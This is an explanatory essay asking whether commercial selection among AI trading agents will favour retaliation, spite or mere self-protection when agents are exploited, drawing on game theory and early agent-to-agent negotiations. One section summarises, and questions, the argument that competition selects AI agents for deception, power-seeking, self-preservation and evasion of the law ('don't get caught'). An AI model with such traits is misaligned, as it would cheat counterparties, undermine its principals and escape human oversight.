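# Will markets favour AI agents that retaliate when exploited?

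## Exploitation, retaliation and selection among trading agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A trading agent reads messages, compares prices, and makes and accepts offers. It acts for a person or firm, called its principal, and trades with a person or another agent, called its counterparty. Some counterparties will cheat, and agents can respond in different ways. If firms keep and copy the agents that do well, profitable responses to cheating will become more common, and these might include a readiness to punish.

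Suppose a retailer's agent buys packaging every month from a supplier's agent at an agreed price. One month the supplier's agent adds a $5,000 surcharge in breach of their contract. The retailer's agent can pay and keep ordering, move next month's order to another supplier, or spend $2,000 of the retailer's money on a documented complaint to the marketplace where both firms trade. The complaint would cost the supplier $10,000 in lost business and recover nothing for the retailer.

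If the agent simply pays, the supplier has exploited it, because exploitation means gaining at a principal's expense by cheating or over-claiming against an agent that does not respond. Moving the order is defensive withdrawal, which means ceasing to cooperate, or leaving, to limit one's own loss. The complaint is costly punishment, which means accepting a loss to lower a counterparty's payoff. Retaliation is a broader term for any conduct that lowers a counterparty's payoff in response to exploitation, whatever the motive. The complaint is therefore retaliation, and so is moving the order if the supplier cannot replace the lost sale, even if the retailer's agent was only looking for a lower bill. The supplier may be unable to tell whether the agent is protecting its principal or punishing the supplier.

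An agent is unexploitable if no counterparty can hold its payoff for long below what its principal would get by refusing to deal. The agent can achieve this by withdrawing, which cuts the loss short, or by punishing exploitation, which deters counterparties from trying it.

Suppose the supplier is about to close for good and nobody else will ever read the complaint, so the $2,000 would neither deter nor protect anyone. An agent that files anyway has a retributive disposition, which is a tendency to punish wrongdoers even when punishment neither deters nor protects. Spite is a desire, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want, as an end in itself. A spiteful agent would therefore see the supplier's $10,000 loss as worth having. An agent can have a retributive disposition without being spiteful. It might file the useless complaint only because its instructions contain a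 flat rule to report every breach, and whoever wrote the rule did not think of this case.

None of this makes punishment itself a defect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can go wrong, acknowledges that willingness to punish defectors is critical to cooperation in many contexts. It calls vengefulness "a crude instrument" for that purpose and suggests that punishments calibrated to avoid needless waste would probably work better.

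### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists model situations like the retailer's as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice in advance. In a trade, cooperating means keeping to the terms and defecting means cheating on them. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), so two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

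Repetition changes this if the players remember earlier rounds and do not know which round is the last, because a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. If they know which round is the last, both defect in it, since neither can retaliate afterwards. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

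A strategy is a rule for playing the whole series. An agent that always cooperates never responds to cheating, and one that always defects cheats everybody. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats whatever the other player did in the round before. Over ten rounds, the strategy on the left earns these totals:

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
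|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 5 against a player that always defects, and then both score 1 point in each of the nine remaining rounds. It never outscores its opponent, but it does well because it gets the full 30 points with cooperative partners and gives defectors very little.

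When tit-for-tat answers a defection with a defection, its own payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the cheat's falls from 5 to 1. Because the same move limits the agent's loss and retaliates against the cheat, tit-for-tat's success in this game cannot show whether a market would reward retaliation or only self-protection.

Adding moves to the game separates these responses to exploitation. In a variant called the optional prisoner's dilemma, either player may abstain, and both then receive a fixed payoff. If that payoff is 2, an agent that abstains after being cheated gets 2 points a round, rather than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. The cheat also gets 2, so leaving protects the agent better and treats the offender more mildly. Costly punishment can be modelled by adding a move that takes 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the other player. An agent that cooperates, is cheated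 and then punishes ends the round at −1, instead of the 0 it would have had by doing nothing. Punishing can benefit the agent only if the prospect of it changes what counterparties do. Commitment can have this effect, because it means being bound to a response in advance so that others adjust to it. An agent known to be bound to punish might seldom have to do so.

### Selection without training

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of what natural selection requires, which is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents (Lewontin's 1970 version required them to inherit fitness, and his 1978 version required them to inherit traits). These conditions don't mention genes, and writers have tried applying them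 to cultural fashions, the immune system and even quantum mechanics, though how far they hold outside living things remains disputed. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) was an early application to AI agents. It argues that agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources, that developers adapt new agents from earlier versions, and that agents that are "more accurate, cheap, or self-preserving" are more likely to displace the rest.

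For trading agents the conditions translate as follows.

- Variation: firms run different setups. A setup is whatever one user can copy from another, meaning the model, the instructions and the surrounding software.
- Copying: users adopt setups that seem to work for others, and keep their own when it works.
- Unequal success: some setups earn their principals more than others do.

Where all three hold, the mix of deployed agents changes because people keep, buy and copy the more successful ones. That is commercial selection. If it gradually changes the average behaviour of deployed agents, the result is drift. (Biologists use "drift" for random changes in the shares of different types. Those go under the name of chance variation here.)

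Suppose, using the payoffs above, that a third of agents always cooperate, a third always defect and a third play tit-for-tat, and that they are paired at random for ten rounds. The cooperators average 20 points, tit-for-tat 23 and the defectors almost 25. Users who copy the top earner will therefore switch to defecting agents, mostly from agents that always cooperate. If this cuts the cooperators to a tenth of the market and the other two types share the rest equally, tit-for-tat averages 20.6 points and the defectors only 15.8, because the defectors meet fewer agents they can keep exploiting. Biologists call it frequency-dependent selection when a behaviour's success depends on how common it is. If the defectors then disappear, tit-for-tat and the cooperators both earn 30 points from every pairing, so only chance changes their shares. Retaliating agents can therefore spread while defectors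 are present and lose their advantage once the defectors are gone.

A trait can meet the three conditions and still not spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha has pointed out one way this can happen, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains: a trait can go with having many offspring, and can on average pass to offspring, but still not increase if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring do not take after them. Suppose a large firm's retaliating agent earns well and hundreds of users copy the setup, but they rewrite the instructions and drop the part about complaints. A few small firms pass their retaliating setups on intact, but hardly anyone wants them. Retaliation is then profitable and sometimes copied faithfully, but its share need not grow. The outcome also depends on which agents count as one population. A setup for buying packaging does not compete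 with one for trading bonds, and a setup that succeeds in one trade may never reach users in the other.

Training changes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves the model's score. Commercial selection can change average behaviour in a market without changing any weights, for example if half the firms replace an instruction to keep suppliers happy with one to contest every breach. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine which organisms survive. It treats both as selection pressures, with gradient descent the most prominent today and replacement after deployment one that could matter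 more in future. The two also interact, since a developer can train its next model to do what sold well in the last.

The same survey describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that shows this kind of inheritance in a laboratory. Language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents inherited successful strategies. Populations of Anthropic's Claude kept cooperation at around 80 to 90%, while those of OpenAI's GPT-4 began at about 70% and declined, and those of Google's Gemini often fell below 60%. These models are now old and the figures will not carry over to current ones, but the results depended on the starting model, which is a reason not to expect selection to produce the same outcome everywhere.

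### Where agents already bargain

Supplier negotiation is the most established use. Walmart has used software from the company Pactum since late 2021. Staff enter a budget and requirements, and the software bargains with human sellers over discounts, payment terms and prices, mainly on contracts too small to justify a purchasing manager's time. Walmart reported reaching deals with about 68% of the suppliers it approached and saving an average of 3%, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*. Pactum says on its website that Walmart has since used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Pactum (2026) counts more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises among its users, but this is the vendor's own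 figure and doesn't show how much each of them delegates. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone all run AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms.

Shopping agents are also spreading. Walmart is introducing tools that let customers authorise an agent, cap its spending or approve each purchase, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. But those agents see the same prices as human shoppers, according to Exame's *US$ 5 trilhões em jogo* (2026), so they have nothing to bargain over.

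Deals with an AI agent on each side are much rarer outside research, where Anthropic, among others, has run experimental markets. On 17 November 2026 Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) announced, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, that its agent and Microsoft's had negotiated a US Treasury trade, which the companies billed as the first of its kind. Microsoft's treasury department told its agent what would count as a satisfactory deal. The agents negotiated the price through a control layer built by BNY, which also let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way, and humans then approved the transaction. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* called it a proof of concept. According to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*, BNY's system records the messages, control checks and human decisions,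 and the bank wants to extend it to repurchase agreements (short-term loans secured on bonds) and to negotiations among several parties. The same article cites a survey in which 47% of chief financial officers would give agents no access to treasury management.

Other banks are at a similar or earlier stage. Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* reported that JPMorgan and the South Korean company Hyundai Card have had agents carry out simulated currency deals and plan to test, in the first half of 2027, whether agents can negotiate with one another. Early adopters on bond desks mostly use agents to gather and analyse information before a trade, according to newmoney's *Οι AI agents μπαίνουν στα dealing rooms*.

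So far, markets have had limited opportunity to select among bargaining agents. In supplier negotiation, the other party is often a person. Where many buyers use one vendor's product, their agents' behaviour may change because the vendor ships an update, not because users copied one another. The BNY trade had preset limits, a full record and a human signature at the end, which left little room for cheating or retaliation. The dispute over retaliation is mostly about what happens if agents deal with each other often and with fewer of those controls.

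### Three positions

One argument is that markets will favour retaliation because agents that hit back when cheated will be cheated less and earn more. Users would then keep and copy these agents, so a readiness to retaliate would spread without anyone training for it. Some instead expect markets to favour agents that protect their principals by checking, refusing and leaving, because these agents avoid most of the losses without spending resources on retaliation. Others expect developers and buyers to determine the outcome, either by forbidding retaliation or by choosing agents for other traits, such as price, reliability and politeness.

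## The case that markets will favour agents that punish

The argument combines results from game theory and economics with a forecast about how people will choose AI agents. Roughly, agents that respond to cheating earn more than agents that don't, and agents known to be ready to punish get better offers. Selection can therefore favour a taste for punishing, even though an agent loses something each time it punishes. These results are theorems or simple arithmetic within their models. We can only conjecture that markets for AI agents resemble those models, and the conjecture is more plausible in some cases than in others.

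### Responding to cheats

Suppose a share e of agents always defect and the rest either always cooperate or play tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperates then averages 30(1 − e) points, based on the totals in the ten-round table above. Tit-for-tat averages 30(1 − e) + 9e, because it gets 9 points against a defector instead of 0.

Tit-for-tat is therefore ahead by 9e points, which is a small advantage in a mostly honest market. If defectors make up a tenth of the market, it earns 27.9 points and the unconditional cooperator earns 27. If they make up a hundredth, the gap shrinks to 0.09 points, and with no defectors there is no gap.

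Unlike a permanent defector, many real cheats would probably learn from how their partners respond. A counterparty might test its partner by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. If the partner defects in the second round, the tester cooperates from then on. Otherwise, it defects for the remaining eight rounds. Over ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points against this tester, while the tester earns 48. Tit-for-tat and the tester earn 29 each. Retaliating is therefore worth 26 points, almost three times the 9 it is worth against a permanent defector, because it changes what the counterparty does next.

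The argument so far is arithmetic, but applying it to AI markets relies on the conjecture that they will contain enough cheats, and that enough of those cheats will test for weakness. Testing would at least be easy, since a program can try a small overcharge on thousands of customers and record which of them paid.

Since tit-for-tat's success can't separate punishment from self-protection, the case for costly punishment needs a game in which responding leaves the agent worse off.

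### Refusing low offers

Economists usually study this with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, here 100 units, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Rejecting a positive offer is costly punishment, because turning down 10 units costs the responder 10 and the proposer 90.

Suppose the proposer wants as much as possible and knows that the responder's agent will accept any offer better than nothing. The proposer offers 1 unit. Now suppose the agent rejects every offer below 40, and the proposer knows this too. The proposer offers 40 and keeps 60, because a lower offer would leave it with nothing. The agent that is ready to punish earns forty times as much as the agreeable one, and it never has to punish because the proposer never makes a low offer. Chlass and Miettinen, who ran an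 experiment on commitment in this game, note that when everyone is fully informed, commitment typically changes only who gets what and wastes nothing.

The result follows necessarily from those assumptions, but it has no particular connection with fairness. An agent known to reject anything below 99 would get 99. If this were the only influence on selection, agents that extort would be favoured as readily as agents that only refuse unfair offers.

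The agent must also be unable to change its mind. Once the proposer has offered 10, an agent free to reconsider does better by accepting, and a proposer who foresees this will ignore the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling centred his theory of bargaining on the idea that a negotiator can gain by giving up the ability to back down. One way to do this is to send a representative whose instructions are hard to change or whose motives differ from the principal's. An AI agent seems well suited to the role. A firm can instruct it to "reject anything below 40", give it no way to ask for permission to settle, and leave it to bargain alone. This works only if the proposer knows the firm has done so, which is a demanding condition.

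People behave more like the stubborn agent than the agreeable one. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), responders in experiments often reject offers below 20% of the total, and about half of proposers offer an even split. A seller used to human buyers may therefore expect some resistance and find an AI agent that accepts everything unusually easy to exploit.

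### Strategic delegation

Economists call it strategic delegation when a principal picks an agent whose incentives differ from its own in order to change how others behave. Theory predicts that principals will often want agents tougher than themselves, but the evidence from experiments with human agents is mixed.

In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play the ultimatum game with delegates. Proposers who used a delegate ended up with a larger share, whether they had to use one or chose to. The design gave them no way to commit themselves through the delegate, so Schelling's mechanism can't explain this gain. But unobserved delegation lowered responders' share, because proposers thought a delegate was more willing to accept a tough offer.

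The second finding is more relevant to the argument because the responder is the side that a counterparty can exploit. It suggests that a firm may get worse offers by sending an agent of unknown character than by bargaining for itself. A supporter of the argument could reply that this makes a reputation for refusing more valuable, since counterparties otherwise expect the agent to give in. But it also means that an agent may gain nothing from being tough if counterparties can't tell that it is.

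Tough bargaining also causes some negotiations to fail. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* describes an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 6% to roughly 15% when people bargained through agents whom they could instruct only once. The main cause was the limits that principals had set for their agents. Paying agents a fixed fee rather than a commission made little difference, because principals who distrusted a fixed-fee agent set tighter limits.

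Principals also do not always choose the aggressive agent when, in theory, they should. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose whether to reward their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. The bonus should make a manager expand production and lead the rival to produce less. Theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did. They were right not to, because managers with different contracts did not play against each other as the theory assumes.

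*Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment on the incentives principals give their agents under two kinds of competition. Under strategic substitutes, one side's aggression makes the other want to pull back, as when a firm cuts production because its rival has expanded. Under strategic complements, each side wants to move in the same direction as the other, as when one price cut leads to another. Principals gave their agents competitive incentives under substitutes, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts cooperative incentives under complements, but principals did not give them, possibly because the agents were already more cooperative than predicted. The ultimatum game with a committed responder belongs with the substitutes, since the proposer's best reply to a responder who will refuse low offers is to offer more. If AI counterparties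 answered toughness with toughness, this part of the argument would be much weaker.

### The indirect evolutionary approach

If principals are unreliable at choosing tough agents on purpose, such agents might still spread because people copy the agents that succeed. Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, compared deliberate choice and evolution as explanations of economic institutions. Under strategic delegation, somebody chooses the agent's preferences for their effect on others. Under indirect evolution, preferences spread without anyone choosing them, because those who hold them prosper.

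The indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari proposed in 1992, distinguishes subjective utility from material payoff. Subjective utility is whatever a player cares about, and players act rationally to maximise it. Material payoff is what a player actually receives, and it determines which preferences become more common. For example, a player might get satisfaction from rejecting an insulting offer. That satisfaction adds nothing to the material payoff, but the preference can still spread if it leads others to make better offers.

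Here, the preference is whatever in an agent's setup makes it retaliate, the material payoff is the principal's profit, and selection is commercial selection. The agent need not calculate anyone's profit when it punishes.

Güth and Yaari assumed that players can recognise each other's preferences. A vengeful responder then gets good offers, for the reason given above, and vengefulness spreads. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, doubted that players can usually do this, since every responder has a motive to pose as vengeful. They wanted to explain the pooled results of three earlier experiments, in which 43% of proposers offered an even split and responders rejected more than 52% of offers below a quarter. In their model, players know how many others are vengeful but not which ones.

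In the model, a proposer can offer only 50 or 1 on the 100-unit scale. Accepting types take either offer, while vengeful types reject the 1 because they enjoy rejecting it more than they would enjoy the unit. Each player meets every other player twice, once as proposer and once as responder. A player's type affects only how it responds, so vengeful players are as willing as accepting players to offer 1 if that earns them more.

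Take a group of ten players, eight accepting and two vengeful. Most responders will accept a low offer, so everybody makes one. The average earnings per opponent are:

| | As proposer | As responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting player | 99 × 7/9 = 77 | 1 | 78 |
| Vengeful player | 99 × 8/9 = 88 | 0 | 88 |

The vengeful player comes out ahead because its rejections hurt every other proposer in the group, while it never has to make an offer to itself. Eight of its nine opponents will accept a low offer, compared with seven of an accepting player's nine. In a group of N players, this difference adds 99/(N − 1) units per opponent to the vengeful player's earnings, and it loses 1 unit per opponent by being vengeful, so vengeful types earn more as long as N is below 100.

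Because vengeful agents earn more, their share grows. Once they make up six of the group of ten, a low offer earns an accepting proposer 33 units on average and a vengeful one 44. An even split earns 50, so everybody switches to it. Nobody then rejects an offer, and both types earn 100 per opponent from the two roles together, so selection no longer favours either type. Tit-for-tat likewise lost its advantage when the defectors disappeared.

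The general theorem covers a population divided into groups, where payoffs are compared across all groups and types occasionally change at random. If the sum to divide is 2, the smallest offer is ε, and groups always stay smaller than 2/ε, proposers will almost always offer an even split in the long run, whatever the starting mix. In larger groups, two outcomes can last. In some groups everyone offers an even split, and in others everyone makes low offers and accepts them. Huck and Oechssler stress that proposers offer an even split because they justifiably fear rejection, not because they like fairness.

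Under the size limit, the group must have fewer than 100 members if the smallest offer is 1 unit in 100, and fewer than ten if it is 10 units. A marketplace where thousands of AI agents trade at random would be too large. A narrow trade in which the same few firms deal with each other every week might be small enough, but that is a guess about how such trades will be organised.

The result also depends on agents adjusting their offers. Huck and Oechssler reran the model with players who follow fixed strategies, and low offers almost always won. Suppose everyone makes fair offers and rejects low ones. Players who make fair offers but would accept anything earn just as much, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, players who make low offers can enter and earn more than everyone else. In the original model, proposers respond to the mix of types they face, which makes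 it easier for vengeful players to restore fair offers. The argument is therefore stronger for agents built on language models, which can presumably adapt in this way, than for scripts with fixed prices.

### How tough selection makes agents

A preference for punishing can vary in strength, and *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) models how that strength evolves. It starts from two biases found in people, the endowment effect (valuing something more because one owns it) and self-serving bias (judging one's own claim fairer than it is). Both make people tougher bargainers than the facts justify. The paper shows that such a bias can survive because an opponent who sees it adjusts, which may raise the tough bargainer's real payoff. For a large class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

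A simple example shows why markets might favour punishing agents only up to a point. Suppose some agents insist on 60 units out of 100 and the others are flexible. Two flexible agents split the sum evenly, a flexible agent that meets an insistent one settles for 40, and two insistent agents fail to agree and get nothing. If a share t of agents are insistent, an insistent agent averages 60(1 − t) and a flexible one 50(1 − t) + 40t. Insistent agents earn more than flexible ones when t is below one fifth, the same when it is one fifth, and less when it is above. At one fifth, every agent averages 48 units, compared with 50 in a market with no insistent agents, because one encounter in 25 ends without a deal.

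*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) finds the same trade-off in a model of disputes between states, where "irrational" toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) proved that tough behaviour survives selection in a two-stage game in which both sides make demands, and that almost the whole surplus may be wasted, far more than in the example. In the ultimatum game, however, selection eliminates toughness unless the proposer directly observes the responder's commitment. That seems to contradict Huck and Oechssler, but when they reran their model with fixed strategies, it also ended in low offers, so whether toughness survives depends heavily on how a model represents behaviour.

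These models leave open what kind of preference selection would produce. *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2007) gives a more specific result. In its model, players sometimes play the ultimatum game and sometimes the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. Players can care about equity (even shares) and reciprocity (returning good or bad treatment), but they must carry the same preferences into both games. When selection depends only on material success, players evolve a strong preference for reciprocity and little concern for equity itself. If the same held for trading agents, selection would produce agents that want to punish bad offers but are willing to make them.

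### Selection on relative performance

So far punishment has had to benefit the punisher, either through better offers or through the advantage that vengeful players have in small groups. The small-group advantage is one example of how selection depends on relative performance, so that an agent can gain by taking a loss if its competitors lose more.

Economists noticed the problem while debating whether markets eliminate badly run firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, described the economy as selecting among actions, so that successful conduct can become common even if nobody foresaw its success. Milton Friedman inferred that surviving firms will be those that maximise profit. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* examined that inference in a model where prices move as some firms grow and others shrink, so the conditions for success change too.

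Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's inference is not generally true. A firm large enough to affect the market can give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors even more. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

For example, suppose two firms sell the same product. Each sells 40 units at a profit of $40 per unit, so each earns $1,600. Every extra unit on the market lowers the price by $1. If the first firm raises its output to 50 units, the profit per unit falls to $30, so the first firm earns $1,500 and the second earns $1,200. The first firm earns $100 less than before but more than its rival, so it wins if an investor keeps only the more profitable firm or if newcomers copy that firm.

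Schaffer calls this conduct spiteful because of its effect on payoffs, but it doesn't require the motive defined earlier as spite. The first firm's owner might simply like high sales. Whether this kind of selection could also give an AI agent that motive is a separate question.

The theorem applies only to firms with market power. Even then, harming a rival makes a firm more likely to be copied only if that rival is a large part of the group it is compared with. Suppose there are many towns, each with two such firms, and newcomers can see profits in all of them. Firms in peaceful towns earn $1,600 each, so newcomers copy them rather than the aggressive firm, which earns $1,500.

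This limits how far Schaffer's result supports punishment by trading agents. A retailer's agent that punishes a supplier harms a counterparty, while the setups it competes with for adoption mostly belong to other retailers. The supplier's loss doesn't improve the agent's standing against them. If the punishment makes the supplier more honest with everyone, the other retailers benefit without having to punish. In Huck and Oechssler's model, counterparties and rivals are the same people, because everyone both makes and receives offers. Bond dealers who buy from and sell to each other are closer to that model than retailers buying packaging are. For the retailer, punishing is worthwhile only if it deters exploitation.

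### From firms to AI agents

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied this style of reasoning to AI in 2023. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* rests on the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Behaviour is "selfish" in this sense if it helps an agent's own design to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends harm.

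The main mechanism in Hendrycks's argument is competition between organisations. Companies that hand more decisions to effective agents overtake companies that hold back, and the most effective agents tend to be those with the weakest constraints. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has options that an agent told "don't break the law" lacks. It may seldom use them, but it does better when they are useful. Deception and power-seeking spread for similar reasons. Generous agents do poorly because, once a few selfish agents appear, the selfish ones live off the rest. A company that builds altruistic agents doesn't solve the problem, since agents from less scrupulous companies will outcompete them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and adds that competition can select for traits people consider immoral even when nobody has immoral intentions.

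These claims about AI are conjectures. The argument draws on the Price equation, a theorem that gives the change in a trait's average from how the trait correlates with success and how faithfully it is passed on. But the equation holds for any population and any trait, so it can't show which traits will succeed in a market for AI agents. Critics also doubt that natural selection is a good model for products that companies design.

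The traits that Hendrycks derives are chiefly deception, power-seeking, self-preservation and weak moral constraints, and retaliation is not among them. But the argument includes the claim that selfish agents exploit generous ones, which is where the case for responding to exploitation starts. Hendrycks also thinks it reasonable to expect AIs to reciprocate with each other, though not with humans once humans have little to offer in return. Reciprocity usually involves withholding help from those who gave none, but the argument does not go as far as costly punishment. Hendrycks also considers it a promising remedy for cooperators to band together against defectors, and so treats resistance to exploiters as a safeguard.

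Hendrycks argues that an agent does better with fewer restrictions because it has more options. In the ultimatum game, though, the stubborn agent does better because it is committed to rejecting low offers and can't accept 10 units even when it would profit from doing so. These claims can both be true, because an extra option can help an agent when its counterparty doesn't anticipate it and hurt the agent when the counterparty does. But somebody who expects markets to remove every constraint has no obvious reason to expect them to preserve a binding rule to punish at a loss, since an agent without the rule can profit by accepting a low offer once it arrives.

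The argument also depends on principals selecting agents by results, and there is laboratory evidence that people do. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* describes a dictator-game experiment by Hamman and colleagues, in which principals hired agents to divide money between the principal and a recipient. Agents earned the same fee each time they were hired, however they divided the money. In the first five rounds the results were much the same as without agents. Over time, principals increasingly picked agents who had given the recipient less, and the recipients' share fell towards nothing. This small-scale commercial selection made the average agent harsher. However, the recipients couldn't refuse or cheat, so agents had nothing to gain from being ready to punish them. The principals were selecting for greed, and they could see each agent's record before hiring.

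## The case that self-protection will win without punishment

People who expect self-protection to win agree that an agent that pays every surcharge will earn less than one that doesn't. But they think a retaliating agent gains mostly because it is no longer an easy target, and that it could get the same benefit by leaving or defecting in return. In their view, paying extra to punish the cheat adds little and may start a fight. If they are right, markets will favour agents that can't be exploited, and few of those agents will file the $2,000 complaint.

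### Feuds between strict retaliators

Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod found that successful strategies retaliated, forgave, were easy to understand and never defected first. But tit-for-tat does badly when players sometimes make moves by mistake.

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents cooperate for four rounds, then one defects by accident in the fifth, perhaps because a bank delays a payment. The other retaliates in the sixth round, while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates in the seventh, and they keep taking turns defecting. Over ten rounds, each agent gets 27 points instead of 30.

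In a longer series, a second accident is equally likely to end the feud or turn it into permanent mutual defection. Over time, each of the four possible combinations of moves occurs in a quarter of the rounds, so each agent averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Rarer errors delay this, but the long-run average is the same whether an agent errs once in a hundred moves or once in a million.

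Feuds occur only between strict retaliators, since an agent that always cooperates will ignore an accidental defection. Tit-for-tat agents therefore lose more to feuds as more of the market adopts the strategy.

### Generous tit-for-tat

The usual remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the other player cooperates and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If both agents err in one move in a hundred and q is 30%, each averages about 2.97 points a round.

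Too much forgiveness makes cheating profitable. A cheat that defects every other round gets 5 points each time it defects, because its partner is responding to its cooperation in the previous round. In the next round it cooperates, and gets 3 points if its partner forgives the defection, which happens with probability q, and nothing otherwise. It averages (5 + 3q)/2 points per round, which exceeds the 3 points from honest dealing when q is above a third. The general formula for this limit in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) also gives a third with these payoffs. A cheat that always defects averages 1 + 4q, so it beats honest dealing only when q is above a half.

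Generosity still loses points against a counterparty that doesn't respond to incentives. With q at 30%, generous tit-for-tat earns 0.7 points a round against a permanent defector, when it could get at least 1 by always defecting. The defector gets only 2.2 points and would have done better by cooperating, but this doesn't help the agent it cheats. A real trading agent would presumably stop forgiving after repeated breaches.

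### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the other player does. Some are extortionate. With the payoffs used here, an extortioner can ensure that its gain above the 1 point from mutual defection is three times its partner's. One way is to cooperate 85% of the time after both players cooperated, 50% after being cheated, 27% after cheating a cooperator, and never after both defected.

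The partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, so its best reply is to cooperate every time. It then averages 1.91 points and the extortioner 3.73. Two extortioners who meet get only 1 point each, because each one's gain above 1 point would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous players. People resisted extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings but reduced the extortioner's more.

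This result supports both sides of the dispute. A market that selected agents by profit would have dropped the extortioners, which fits the case for self-protection, but only because their partners were willing to lose money to resist them. An agent that maximised its own payoff would have given in and taken the 1.91.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund described two types of strategy, partners and rivals, in *Partners or rivals?* (2015). Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak later used these types to organise the field in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (2018). A partner gets the full 3 points a round when it plays against itself, and if the other player pushes it below 3, that player ends up below 3 too. A rival never earns less than the other player. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner if it forgives less than a third of defections. Extortioners and permanent defectors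 are rivals.

In *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), Martin Nowak accepts that a partner will sometimes earn less than its counterparty, because the counterparty would still have done better by cooperating fully. Small populations and short relationships favour rivals, while large populations and lasting relationships favour partners.

For most firms, being a partner should be enough. A retailer's agent competes for adoption with other retailers' agents, so it isn't harmed by earning less than the supplier. Bond dealers may again be an exception, because they compete with their counterparties.

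Murase and Baek looked for strategies that are both partners and rivals, which they call friendly rivals. Tit-for-tat is one if nobody ever makes a mistake. When players make mistakes, the two aims conflict, because a partner has to forgive an accidental defection and a rival has to punish a deliberate one, and the two defections look the same when they happen. A longer memory helps, since the other player's next few moves can show whether the defection was deliberate. Among deterministic strategies, Murase and Baek found no friendly rivals with a memory of one round, 8 out of 65,536 with two rounds, and about 7 trillion with three, or roughly one in every 2.6 million.

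They singled out one of these, CAPRI, because people can follow its rules:

- Cooperate as long as both players have been cooperating.
- After defecting by mistake, accept one punishment and keep cooperating.
- If the other player breaks off cooperation, defect once and then cooperate again.
- If both are defecting and either player cooperates, go back to cooperation.
- In every other case, defect.

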